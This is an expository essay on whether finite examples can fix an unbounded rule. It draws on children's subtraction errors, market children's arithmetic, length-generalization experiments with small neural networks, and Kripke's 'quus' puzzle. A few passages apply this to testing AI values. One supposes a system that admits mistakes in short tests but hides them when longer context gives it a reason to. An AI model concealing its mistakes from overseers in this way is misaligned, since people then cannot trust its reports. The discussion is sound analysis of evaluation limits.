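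Systematic behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The pupil applies a definite procedure to numbers of any length and never hesitates over a new case, which would be good evidence if the answers were right. Regular answers show only that the pupil is following some rule. Problems that need borrowing show that this pupil's rule is wrong, and the wrong digits help to identify it. For example, seeing that the pupil answered 54 to 65 − 19 is much more informative about the method used than knowing only that the answer was wrong.

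### Where the wrong rules come from

VanLehn thinks pupils mostly work out procedures from examples, even though teachers spend much of the lesson explaining the procedures. His best illustration is a bug called Always-Borrow-Left. The textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the pupil borrows from the 6. Because the 6 is both the next digit to the left and the leftmost digit, "borrow from the leftmost column" fits every example. On 365 − 109, this rule borrows from the 3 and gives 166 instead of 256. Six pupils made this error. Their rule is a rival rule in the sense defined earlier, and only a longer problem can distinguish it from the correct one.

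If the pupils had relied on the teacher's words, they would have made different mistakes. A teacher explaining 65 − 19 would probably talk about borrowing from "the tens column", and a pupil who took that literally would keep borrowing from the tens in longer problems, even when subtracting in the tens column itself. VanLehn reports that nobody had observed this error.

The theory as a whole has had mixed success. VanLehn's computer model of learning from examples produced 25 of the 76 observed bugs, along with seven so strange that no pupil is likely to have them. Learning from examples could account for 85% of the bugs under a looser standard, which requires only that a bug can be described in terms of features visible in the examples. That figure is for what such a theory might explain, and shouldn't count as a confirmed prediction. Still, learning from examples does seem to be a large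 part of how bugs arise.

Other bugs arise when pupils get stuck. For example, a pupil who has not learned how to borrow from a zero may get stuck on 305 − 109, which equals 196. Brown and VanLehn think that pupils improvise a patch at this point. One may skip the step that reduces the next digit and get 206, and another may reduce the 3 instead and get 106. The same pupil may use one patch on one problem and the other on the next, so bugs can change within a single test, and a pupil who is consistent on one page of sums may not make the same errors the next day.

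A pupil who knew what borrowing was for could work out that a hundred can be exchanged for ten tens. VanLehn compares this kind of knowledge to an expert cook's. A novice can follow a recipe for gravy, but an expert knows that the flour is there to thicken it, and can use cornstarch when the flour runs out. This is close to the explanatory sense of understanding. VanLehn tested five adults for it by changing the rules of arithmetic slightly, for example by asking them to add from left to right. All five could do ordinary arithmetic, but one failed all nine altered tasks and the other four managed only some.

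VanLehn cites the reverse case, from interviews by the psychologist Lauren Resnick. Some pupils explained well how and why borrowing works, then made systematic borrowing errors on paper. An interview alone would not have revealed their faulty procedure, just as ordinary sums would not have revealed the adults' lack of insight.

### Market sums and school sums

Children also sometimes use a correct method in one setting but not in another. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) reports on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren in Delhi with no experience of selling.

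The researchers first sent undercover buyers to the stalls. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, then hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 + 21 = 37 and give 163 rupees in change. The buyers chose unusual quantities so that children couldn't rely on memorised prices. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children were right by their second try, and most used no paper. On a standard school test, only 54% of the same children could do two-digit subtraction and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. The children did no better when the researchers asked similar questions aloud, so reading difficulties don't explain the gap.

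In Delhi the researchers gave the schoolchildren similar tasks, with a pretend market in the classroom in place of a stall.

| Task in Delhi | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three market sales, real or pretend | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
| Imaginary sales described by the researcher | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, no context | 45% | 59% |
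| Shopping word problem, no paper | 36% | 1% |

The first four rows compare 400 working children with 200 schoolchildren, and the last two come from a later round with different children. In the word problem, a boy goes shopping with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90, and he buys 450 grams of the first and 200 grams of the second. The children had to say how much he had left (137 rupees). In the later round, the researchers also repeated the pretend market with a time limit and no paper, and only 10% of the schoolchildren gave the right change.

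The two groups calculated differently. Many working children broke a sum into easier parts, so that 11 × 43 became 10 × 43 plus another 43. That method uses place value, which is also the basis of the written procedures they had failed to master. Some schoolchildren worked out 24 × 8 by writing down 24 eight times and adding, or by making tally marks. They often reached the answer, but far too slowly to serve a customer. The researchers think questions that look like schoolwork lead working children to drop their own methods for half-learned school ones. Their use of pen and paper fits this explanation, since 4% used it for a sale of their own goods and 58% for a sum with no context.

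Nerves and lack of effort seem to explain little of the gap. Offering money for correct answers made no detectable difference to the working children's performance, and encouragement didn't improve their subtraction. Hints to imagine a sale or to round the numbers didn't help either.

The paper's title is still somewhat stronger than its evidence. Schoolchildren scored 96% on imaginary sales when they had paper and plenty of time, so they could apply school arithmetic to shopping under those conditions. When the researchers gave children the same additions and multiplications with and without a concrete setting, the working children scored 72% with it and 64% without it, while the schoolchildren scored 73% with it and 78% without it. Wording alone changes scores by only a few points. The big gaps appear when the setting also calls for a different method, such as long division for the stallholders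 or multi-step mental arithmetic for the schoolchildren. Giving change also differs somewhat from written subtraction, because a seller can count up from 37 to 200 without borrowing.

Comparisons between the working children and the schoolchildren also need caution, because the schoolchildren were on average a grade ahead and nobody assigned children at random to markets or classrooms. In Delhi, the researchers also accepted prices rounded to a nearby multiple of five, as is customary in Indian markets. None of this explains why the same working children did so well at their stalls and so badly at school division.

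Other research also finds that arithmetic is less of a single skill than it appears. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review, describes a study of 291 children aged five to nine in which those who calculated better also tended to be better at estimating and at deriving new facts from known ones. But it also reports that individuals can be strong in almost any component and weak in another. The stallholders understood market arithmetic in the behavioural sense, and the way they split up sums suggests that many had a sound procedure as well. But many lacked part of what understanding means in the explanatory sense, the ability to recognise and use the same arithmetic in a new setting. Longer or harder market sums wouldn't have revealed this. A test for it has to change the setting while keeping the calculation as similar as possible.

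## Experiments with small networks trained on short sums

An experimenter can list every sum that a small neural network has seen, unlike those a schoolchild has seen, because the network starts with random weights and learns only from the examples it receives. Most researchers train the network on short sums, test it on longer ones and accept only completely correct answers.

Two networks with the same design and training data can behave differently on long sums if they were trained with different random seeds. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which sets the starting weights and shuffles the training examples. Some researchers publish the score of their best run, while others publish the median or average. A successful best run shows that a design can learn to extrapolate, but another run may still fail.

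### From two digits to three

Shintani trained a one-layer network on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. The network got 92% of these sums right, averaged over five seeds. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number in the same sums, so that 49+07 became 049+007, accuracy fell to 0.08%.

The network had learned each digit's position in the string, and the extra zeros moved the digits. Shintani tried four other ways of handling position, three of them designed for arithmetic, and all scored below 0.1%. Only training on the same 10,000 sums in both layouts helped much. It raised the score on the padded sums to 44%, but the score on real three-digit sums such as 241 + 320 was still zero.

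The next fault was that the network had learned the rival rule "write the carry in the hundreds place". It strongly favored the carry digit over the correct digit there. More practice on familiar sums did not remove this bias, but training on examples aimed at the fault reversed it. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network then got the top two digits of the answer right 69% of the time, up from almost never. But it got the whole answer right only 3% of the time, because it put the wrong tens and units after them.

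Shintani took networks in which this carry fault had been repaired and compared two kinds of further training. One used examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones, and the other used the same number of control examples. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the networks scored 54% after the first kind and 31% after the second. A larger, two-layer network scored 73% and 42%. When the larger network got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the mistake was nearly always in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. In a final round with ten seeds, training on examples aimed at this error raised the score on the hardest sums, those with four-digit answers, from 66% to 82%.

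A pupil who knew the column facts and worked from right to left would not have needed these repairs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the network was tiny and had never fully mastered two-digit sums. The 82% also measures how well the network responded to extra teaching, not how far it could extrapolate. Still, the experiment shows that knowing every fact a task requires is different from knowing the procedure for combining them.

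### A network that could multiply 100-digit numbers but fail on extra zeros

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), by Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, introduced the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same small operation repeatedly across the whole input. After training on much shorter numbers, it added and multiplied 2,000-bit binary numbers (about 600 decimal digits) without error. Two rival designs scored zero on addition at that length.

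Those were the best results from several seeds. Training often failed, and researchers could keep trying. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports how many of 7,290 training runs of the Neural GPU on binary multiplication succeeded. Adding random noise to the weight adjustments made success less dependent on the starting weights and settings.

Even the successful networks could fail on simple problems. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, 2016) describes one that multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly. It also got 2 × 2 right, but could fail when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it.

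Random testing would almost certainly have missed this, because a string of 100 random digits begins with 99 zeros only about once in 10^99 tries. Long carries are also rare. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 digit pairs. Suppose a network works out each carry by looking back only ten columns. Its rule is wrong, but the chance that a random 1,000-digit sum has ten columns in a row that add up to 9 is about one in ten million. A test of ten thousand random sums would almost certainly miss the fault, while 999…999 + 1 would expose it. Longer tests are therefore less useful than they look unless the tester also picks sums on which the likely wrong rules would fail. The same applies to using this method on values.

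### Showing the network where the columns are

Transformers have particular trouble with long sums, partly because they write from left to right. To answer 289 + 173 = 462, a transformer has to produce the 4 first, although the 4 depends on carries from both of the other columns. Researchers often reverse the digits, so that the network writes 264 and can start with the units, as a pupil does.

Another aid is the index hint, a marker placed before each digit to show its column. With hints and reversed digits, the same sum becomes a9b8c2+a3b7c1=a2b6c4. The network no longer has to work out that the 9 goes with the 3, because both follow an "a".

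Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization but Not Robustly*, combined these aids with different position encodings. With the best combination, standard transformers handled sums 2.5 times as long as those in training (100 digits versus 40). Without the hints, every position encoding failed even within the training lengths, in the best of ten runs. Even with the hints, success on long sums varied widely with the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

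Position encoding matters too. An absolute encoding gives each place in the sequence its own label, so a network trained on short sums has never used the labels for later places. A relative encoding records how far apart two tokens are. A third method, position coupling, gives the same label to all digits with the same place value, so the two units digits share a label with the units digit of the answer. The labels start from a random number in each training example, so the network practises with high labels as well as low ones. McLeish and colleagues (2024) used a version called Abacus to train a 16-layer transformer on sums of up to 20 digits. According to Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, it could then add 100-digit numbers.

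Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, tested extrapolation to longer lists of numbers as well as longer numbers. They trained networks to write running totals on a scratchpad, the text a network produces before its final answer, so that each step adds only two numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. One set of position labels shows which digits share a column, and another shows which number to add to which total.

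The training problems had at most ten numbers of ten digits each. In tests with up to thirty numbers of thirty digits, the median accuracy was at least 90%. Networks with the same scratchpad but other position encodings failed completely once problems reached thirteen numbers of thirteen digits. Networks trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits had a median accuracy of at least 78% on problems of up to 20 digits by 15 digits. The designers had to fix the highest position label before training, so even a network that had learned addition perfectly would have a maximum problem length.

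### Same training, different rules

If longer sums need more steps, a network that can repeat a step should have an advantage. This is the idea behind looped transformers, which pass the input through the same block of layers many times. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compares several ways of choosing the number of loops in training. The researchers trained each version 32 times on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, then tested it on sums of 20 to 60 digits.

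| Loops used in training | Right after some number of loops | Right when the method picks the number | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, give or take up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Number chosen by a learned rule | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

The first column of scores is generous because it counts an answer as right if the network produced it after any number of loops in the range tested. To get these scores in practice, someone with the answer key would have to choose when to stop the network. The standard deviations are for this column.

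Individual networks varied widely around the averages. With a fixed number of loops, and among networks with similar scores on short sums, some stayed accurate on sums far longer than those in training, while others became much less accurate soon after 20 digits. Fixing the starting weights did not remove these differences, and neither did fixing the order of the examples. Evidently, several rules could produce good scores on the training lengths, and chance partly determined which one each network learned.

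Varying the number of loops during training made the runs more alike, but more consistent runs are not necessarily more accurate. On a different task, copying a sequence, the learned stopping rule cut the standard deviation across runs from 13.2 points to 2.7 compared with one loop per symbol, but the generous score fell from 69% to 43%.

Seed variation matters for trust because developers retrain their systems. A test of one network is much weaker evidence about the next network than about the one tested, even if both were trained on the same data and do equally well on familiar cases. This could also apply to a system trained to be honest, though the arithmetic experiments cannot show how large the effect would be.

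### A memory for the carry

The best result in addition so far comes from *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026), which gives a transformer a small memory component. The component stores a few numbers, only four for addition, and updates them after each input symbol. Mohri trained the network on numbers of 10 to 40 digits and tested it on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. It got every digit right at every length, with a standard deviation below 0.05 points over five seeds.

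A standard transformer of similar size scored zero at 100 digits. It was a weak baseline, because it used an absolute position encoding and its training had not included the labels for later positions. The perfect score of the network with the memory is still impressive, although random 1,000-digit sums would contain few long carries, as explained above.

Addition requires little memory, which helps explain Mohri's success. Someone working from right to left has to remember only whether there is a carry. Mohri chose a type of memory suited to switching between a few states and removed the position encoding. The network still had to learn from examples which digits create, pass on or end a carry. But it would have had great difficulty learning a rule such as "stop carrying after column 60", because it wasn't given column positions.

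Designers supplied part of the solution in all the successful cases.

| Design | Longest sums in training | Longest sums in tests | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits and index hints | 40 digits | 100 digits | The order of work and a marker for each column |
| Abacus | 20 digits | 100 digits | Labels that line up the columns |
| Position coupling with a scratchpad | Ten 10-digit numbers | Thirty 30-digit numbers | Column labels, number labels and the running-total method |
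| Looped transformer | 19 binary digits | 60 binary digits | A repeated step and, in some versions, the number of repeats |
| Added memory | 40 digits | 1,000 digits | A memory suited to carrying, with no position labels |

This help is legitimate, since teachers also tell children to line up the columns, start on the right and write down the carry. But it changes the explanation of the result. Examples of short sums fit many rules, and the designers made the correct one easier to learn because they already knew what it was. Anyone who wanted to make honesty generalize in the same way would need to know its structure nearly as well, and nobody has an equivalent of the column layout for it.

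### The remainder after dividing by 100

Sometimes a network extrapolates perfectly without any of this help. In addition modulo 100, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 100, so 11,234 + 15,678 = 26,912 gives 12. Xu and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 of these problems, where the longer number had four digits. They used an absolute position encoding, which usually prevents length generalization. They also trained networks with other divisors and tested all the networks on numbers of up to nine digits.

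| Divisor | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 to 9 digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.9–1.2% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 32.3–33.7% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.5–98.9% |

Both networks appear to have learned to use only the last four digits of each number, though someone judging by the first two rows might conclude that one had understood remainders and the other had memorised its examples. Ignoring the earlier digits is harmless for a divisor of 100, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits. In the example above, 34 + 78 = 112, which also leaves 12 when divided by 100.

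For a divisor of 101, every digit matters. Ignoring the fifth digits turns 11,234 + 15,678 into 1,234 + 5,678 = 6,912, which leaves a remainder of 44 when the correct answer is 46. Because 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, the answer is off by the sum of the ignored digits, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. With five-digit numbers, that sum is always between 1 and 18, so the network scores exactly zero. With longer numbers, the error is sometimes a multiple of 101, and the network is right about once in 101 tries.

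The same rule explains the 33% in the third row. For a divisor of 150, ignoring the extra digits changes the remainder by 0, 50 or 100, so about a third of the answers are right. As with the pupil who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, the partial score came from applying a wrong rule consistently. For a divisor of 200, the rule would give 100%, but the network scored slightly lower, so it did not follow the rule perfectly. Xu and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary four-digit sums also cut longer numbers down to their last four digits.

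A network can therefore extrapolate without limit because the new part of the task doesn't matter. Tests of values could easily have the same problem. Suppose developers train a system to admit its mistakes in short conversations, then test it in long ones where the extra text has nothing to do with the mistake. A system that ignores the extra text will pass. That result is useful, but it is only weak evidence of how the system will behave when the extra text gives it a reason to hide the mistake.

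### Networks that learn to count

A few experiments are closer to the studies of children. In *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, Gupta and Varma (2023) trained two small networks on the successor function, using pairs such as 56 → 57 from the range 0 to 99. They trained on a random 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest, with 25 runs for each network.

The "count list" network had a separate unit for every number, like a child who has memorised number words without noticing any pattern in them. In every run, it got all the training pairs right and none of the others. Its failure on the others was almost inevitable, because each number is the successor of only one other number. If 56 → 57 is missing from training, the network never sees an example in which 57 is the right answer.

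The other network had separate units for the tens and ones digits, so it could in principle learn from 46 → 47 and 66 → 67 that a 6 in the ones place becomes a 7. It got 93% of the training pairs right and 24% of the others. This agrees with Yang's view that children get past memorisation by noticing the structure of number words. But the network did much worse on new pairs than the children in Cheung's study who could count to 80, who were nearly perfect on the Unit task. Neither network could write 100, so neither could have shown that it understood endless counting.

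Mohri also trained a network with a memory to count the 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, modulo 5. It learned from strings of 40 symbols and was more than 99% accurate on strings of 1,000. This is counting in a circle, like the clock that Rips and colleagues imagined, and it needs only five states however long the string is. Accuracy fell slightly near 1,000 symbols because rounding errors built up, and calculating with more decimal places fixed this. This was clearly a failure of performance rather than competence, since the fix changed only the precision of the calculation and not the rule.

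Yuan, Xiang and colleagues (2020) compared children and a network directly in *Learning the generative principles of a symbol system from limited examples*. In their first study, 40 preschoolers with an average age of four and a half saw and heard 36 numbers over three days, in storybooks and a card game. Nobody explained place value. In the test, the children heard a number such as "eight hundred and seven" and chose which of two written numbers matched it. Their scores rose from 61% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. In a second study, with 66 children, scores on pairs in which both numbers were new rose from 53% to 64%. Control groups who did similar activities without matching number names to written numbers did not improve reliably.

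The researchers then trained a network to name pictures of written numbers, using 64 examples. On one measure, its score on pairs of new numbers rose from 49% to 83%. On another, it rose only from 72% to 77%. Untrained networks can't know any number names, so the second measure must partly reflect something other than knowledge of number names. The children and the network both had the most trouble with pairs that have the same digits in a different order, such as 306 and 360.

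Yuan and colleagues think that both the children and the networks relied on many partial clues. "Hundred" usually goes with three digits, and "two" and "twenty" both suggest a 2 somewhere. Such clues also work for numbers a learner has never seen, so the learner appears to know the principle of place value. They work less well when the two choices differ only in the order of their digits. The shared pattern of errors shows that both children and networks can succeed on new cases by using a collection of clues with no general rule behind it, though it doesn't prove that they learn in the same way.

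### Longer sums and new kinds of sum

For someone who knows the 200 column facts and the procedure for combining them, a 50-digit sum contains nothing new except its length. A learner who has never added anything to 0, however, is missing 38 of the 200 facts, because 19 of the 100 digit pairs include a 0 and each can occur with or without a carry. For this learner, even a one-digit sum like 6 + 0 is a new kind of case.

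In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether language models could extend arithmetic to zero. They trained networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 10,000 short problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The test problems used zero as a number, as in 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 or 3 − 3 = 0. Every network failed, including those that had first learned English from a large collection of text without arithmetic. Two models with about a billion weights also failed.

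Including a few problems with zero in the training set made a great difference. With 64 such problems among the 10,000, the network that had learned English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Networks that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. Knowing a language helped the networks learn about zero, but they still needed examples of it.

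Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. Networks did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, and worst when it was 0 or 9. In base eight, where the highest digit is 7, they did worst when 0 or 7 was missing. A missing 5 has neighbours on both sides, and the networks seem to have treated it like those neighbours. Zero is therefore hard partly because, like 9, it lies at the edge of the range.

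It would be harsh to conclude from this that the networks understood nothing about addition, because the training problems did not show what 0 means when it stands alone. Working that out would have been closer to discovery than to extending a rule. A very clever learner might have noticed the gap between −1 and 1 and guessed that 0 belonged there, but people took many centuries to go from using a mark for an empty place to treating zero as a number.

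The distinction matters for values because unfamiliar situations can differ from training in either way. Raising the stakes of a gamble from $10 to $10 million is like lengthening a sum, since only the amounts change. A gamble with someone else's money may bring in a consideration that no training example included, such as consent. Handling larger stakes well gives little reason to expect a model to handle new considerations well, so developers have to test the two separately.

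A learner can sometimes handle new kinds of cases, but it needs something beyond the examples to do so. Shintani wrote a simple program that builds answers from the column facts in its training set. It scored 100% on a random fifth of the two-digit sums, but zero on sums whose pair of units digits never appeared in training. When Shintani kept the same training examples but built in the assumption that a + b = b + a, so that the program could use 8 + 3 to work out 3 + 8, the score rose from zero to 85%.

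## Theory: when finite examples can fix an unbounded rule

Shintani's program needed a built-in assumption because its examples alone did not determine every answer. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s that no finite set of examples determines a rule. More recently, computer scientists have worked out what a learner needs besides examples, at least for some simple kinds of learner.

### Adding 2 after 1000

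In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue number series. The teacher says to add 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is continuing in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally have understood the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. The teacher can't refute this by pointing to the earlier numbers, because they fit both rules.

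Saul Kripke applies the problem to addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose somebody has never added a number as large as 57. Faced with 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that what they had always meant by "plus" was a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, they should have answered 5. All their earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition.

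Recording that 68 + 57 = 125 excludes this version of quus, but the threshold could be any other number. A finite record of sums contains a largest number, M, and every version of quus with a threshold above M agrees with the entire record. Each new sum can exclude some versions, but infinitely many always remain. The rule that adds correctly up to 60 digits and then drops its carries is similar.

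Explaining addition in other words doesn't help. Someone might say that they learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. Kripke's sceptic answers that by "count" they may have meant "quount", which is to count in the usual way unless one of the heaps had 57 or more objects, and then to say "5".

Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in scientific predictions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invents the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald not examined until after the date will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

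Kripke's sceptic also claims, more radically, that no fact of any kind makes it true that a person means addition and not quus. We can decide whether to trust a learner without settling this, as long as we have a good reason to expect one continuation and not another.

### Dispositions, simplicity and practice

A natural reply is that people who mean addition are disposed to say 125, even if nobody ever asks them. A trained network has dispositions in a particularly clear sense, since its weights determine what it would output for any input it can read. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. The pupil who never reset the carry would reliably answer 1,345 to 328 + 917, so on this view the pupil was correctly computing some other function.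 Appealing instead to what people would say if they had unlimited memory and never slipped requires knowing which answers are slips, and therefore which rule they are following.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which needs an extra clause, and scientists often choose between theories on this basis. Goodman objects that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the extra clause to define "green", because a green thing is grue if someone examines it before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution is to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions. That describes human habits well enough, but a neural network need not share them.

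In Kripke's own solution, a community accepts someone as adding if their answers agree with everyone else's often enough, and corrects them if they don't. This is a plausible account of teaching, since a real teacher would step in at 1004. It is less useful for deciding whom to trust, because the correction comes after the error. The community has also done only finitely many sums, and its members could all make the same mistake. Communities also disagree about values, although the philosopher John McDowell extends similar ideas about shared practice to moral concepts.

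### A limit on the possible rules

In all these puzzles, the learner could be following any rule. If something limits the possible rules in advance, finite evidence can be enough to identify the right one.

Suppose a machine adds two numbers by reading one column at a time from the right and writing one digit for each. Its only memory of earlier columns is its internal state, which is one of ten. A correct adder of this type needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry". When both machines work on the same sum, they are in one of 10 × 2 = 20 possible combinations of states before each column.

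In the shortest sum on which the two machines' answers differ, no combination can occur twice before the column where the answers first differ. If one did, deleting the columns between the two occurrences would leave a shorter sum on which the machines still differ. The shortest such sum therefore has at most 20 columns. So if the ten-state machine gets every sum of up to 20 columns right, it gets all longer sums right too.

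A machine that drops its carries after 60 columns is not a counterexample, because it would need more than 60 states to keep track of the columns. But a random sample of sums is not enough for the guarantee, and nobody could check every pair of twenty-digit numbers. A tester who could see the internal states would have only 10 × 100 = 1,000 cases to check, one for each combination of state and digit pair.

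Kripke's sceptic could still ask what makes it true that the machine has ten states. Engineers have a good practical answer, that they built it with ten states. Nobody can give that answer about Wittgenstein's pupil, though children do seem to bring some limits on the rules they consider, such as the expectation that excludes looping number systems.

### Programs that suit a transformer

Transformers are far more complicated than a ten-state machine, so theorists first need a way to describe the rules a transformer can follow. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses a programming language called RASP, whose instructions match the operations inside a transformer. Each line of a program takes up at most one layer, and programs can't loop because the number of layers is fixed. The paper restricts RASP further to get RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable".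 A RASP-L program can compare the order of two positions in the text or step from one position to the next, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably extrapolate to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- The procedure is simple enough to write in RASP-L.
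- The training examples are so varied that no shorter program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

This version of the simplicity reply specifies the language in which simplicity is measured. A rule is simple if it is short in a language that suits transformers, regardless of how simple it looks to people. The choice of language affects the predictions. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which an existing simplicity measure based on polynomial degree predicts the wrong continuation and theirs predicts the right one.

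One of their tasks is counting. Given 2 and 5, the network should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then a stop sign. A short program can do this for lists of any length. It looks at the last number written, stops if that is the end number, and otherwise writes the next number. After training on lists of up to 50 numbers, a network was nearly perfect on lists of 100. When all the training lists had the same length, it didn't extrapolate at all, presumably because "stop after that many numbers" fitted the examples just as well. But all the lists used numbers from 0 to 155, so the network could have memorised which number follows which. It had learned to write longer lists, which is less than a child learns on discovering that numbers never end.

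Ordinary addition is hard to write in RASP-L, partly because it requires arithmetic with positions, but reversed digits and index hints make a short program possible. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks with index hints but without reversed digits, a format that requires a longer program. These networks extrapolated on random sums but failed completely on sums with the longest possible carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. A rule that computes each carry from only a few columns would produce this pattern. Networks trained on equal proportions of all carry lengths extrapolated even on the hardest sums.

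The conjecture is about what usually happens, and Zhou and colleagues neither expected nor found perfect extrapolation. It is also hard to refute, because failing to find a short program does not show that none exists.

### From some length onwards

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner that works in stages. At stage n, the learner receives the right answers for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. Of all the transformers that can read n tokens and get all those answers right, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score rises with the number of layers, the precision of the calculations and the size of the weights. It also rises if distant positions affect each other through attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier token contributes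 to the current one.

The theorem covers tasks that one procedure can solve at every length, with two limits on how it uses positions. Position labels must repeat in a fixed cycle, and any other effect of position must depend only on the distance between two tokens and disappear beyond some fixed distance. Huang and colleagues call an imaginary network that runs such a procedure on inputs of unlimited length a "limit transformer". They prove that if a task has one, then from some stage onwards the learner always picks a network that is right on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length of its examples.

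In the proof, the complexity score stays below a fixed level, so the networks can contain only finitely many different procedures. Each wrong procedure fails at some length, and the learner discards it once the examples reach that length, so eventually no wrong procedures remain.

Real training doesn't meet these assumptions. It uses a sample of inputs, may not fit them perfectly, and doesn't search for the lowest score, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual starting weights push it toward low scores. The theorem also doesn't specify when the learner becomes reliable. That could happen at 50 tokens or at 50 million, and someone watching the learner couldn't tell whether it had happened.

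### How long is long enough?

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate a sufficient length for some small limit transformers. They argue that for every long input, there is a short one that can replace it. For example, if a network's answer depends only on the proportions of tokens in the input, it gives the same answer for three million a's and one million b's, in any order, as it does for aaab. Two such networks that agree on aaab must therefore also agree on the long input.

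For networks with one layer, they prove that nearly equal outputs on all inputs of up to N tokens guarantee nearly equal outputs on all inputs. Apart from a constant factor, N is the larger of these two quantities:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the length of the cycle of position labels, S is the number of different tokens, τ is how far other effects of position reach, and ε is the permitted error. With 8 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first quantity is 2^16, or 65,536. Doubling the number of different tokens multiplies the second by 64. These lengths are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Izzo and colleagues note that the first may be too pessimistic.

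They prove a similar result for two layers under different assumptions, including unlimited precision and no position labels. The sufficient length can then grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general formula can exist for larger networks, even those with two layers. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because Izzo and colleagues require each part of the network to respond smoothly to small changes, while Yang and colleagues allow sudden jumps.

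Their proof in effect constructs a version of quus. The transformers they study can count tokens and compare the counts, which is enough to check whether the counts solve an equation in whole numbers. The rival rule is "follow the intended rule, unless the input encodes a solution to this equation". The two rules are identical unless the equation has a solution, in which case they differ, though perhaps only on an enormously long input. If there were a formula for a sufficient training length, a computer could find out whether the equation has a solution by checking every input up to that length. But Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no general method can determine whether such equations have solutions, so the formula can't exist. Programs of any given size still have some sufficient length, because there are only finitely many of them, but there is no general way to calculate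 it.

A formula for the required length does exist for networks that also round their calculations inside attention, because rounding lets them count only up to a fixed limit. But that length can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network with p bits of precision that accepts an input only if it contains at least 2^p a's. With 20 bits, this rule differs from "reject everything" only on inputs of more than a million tokens.

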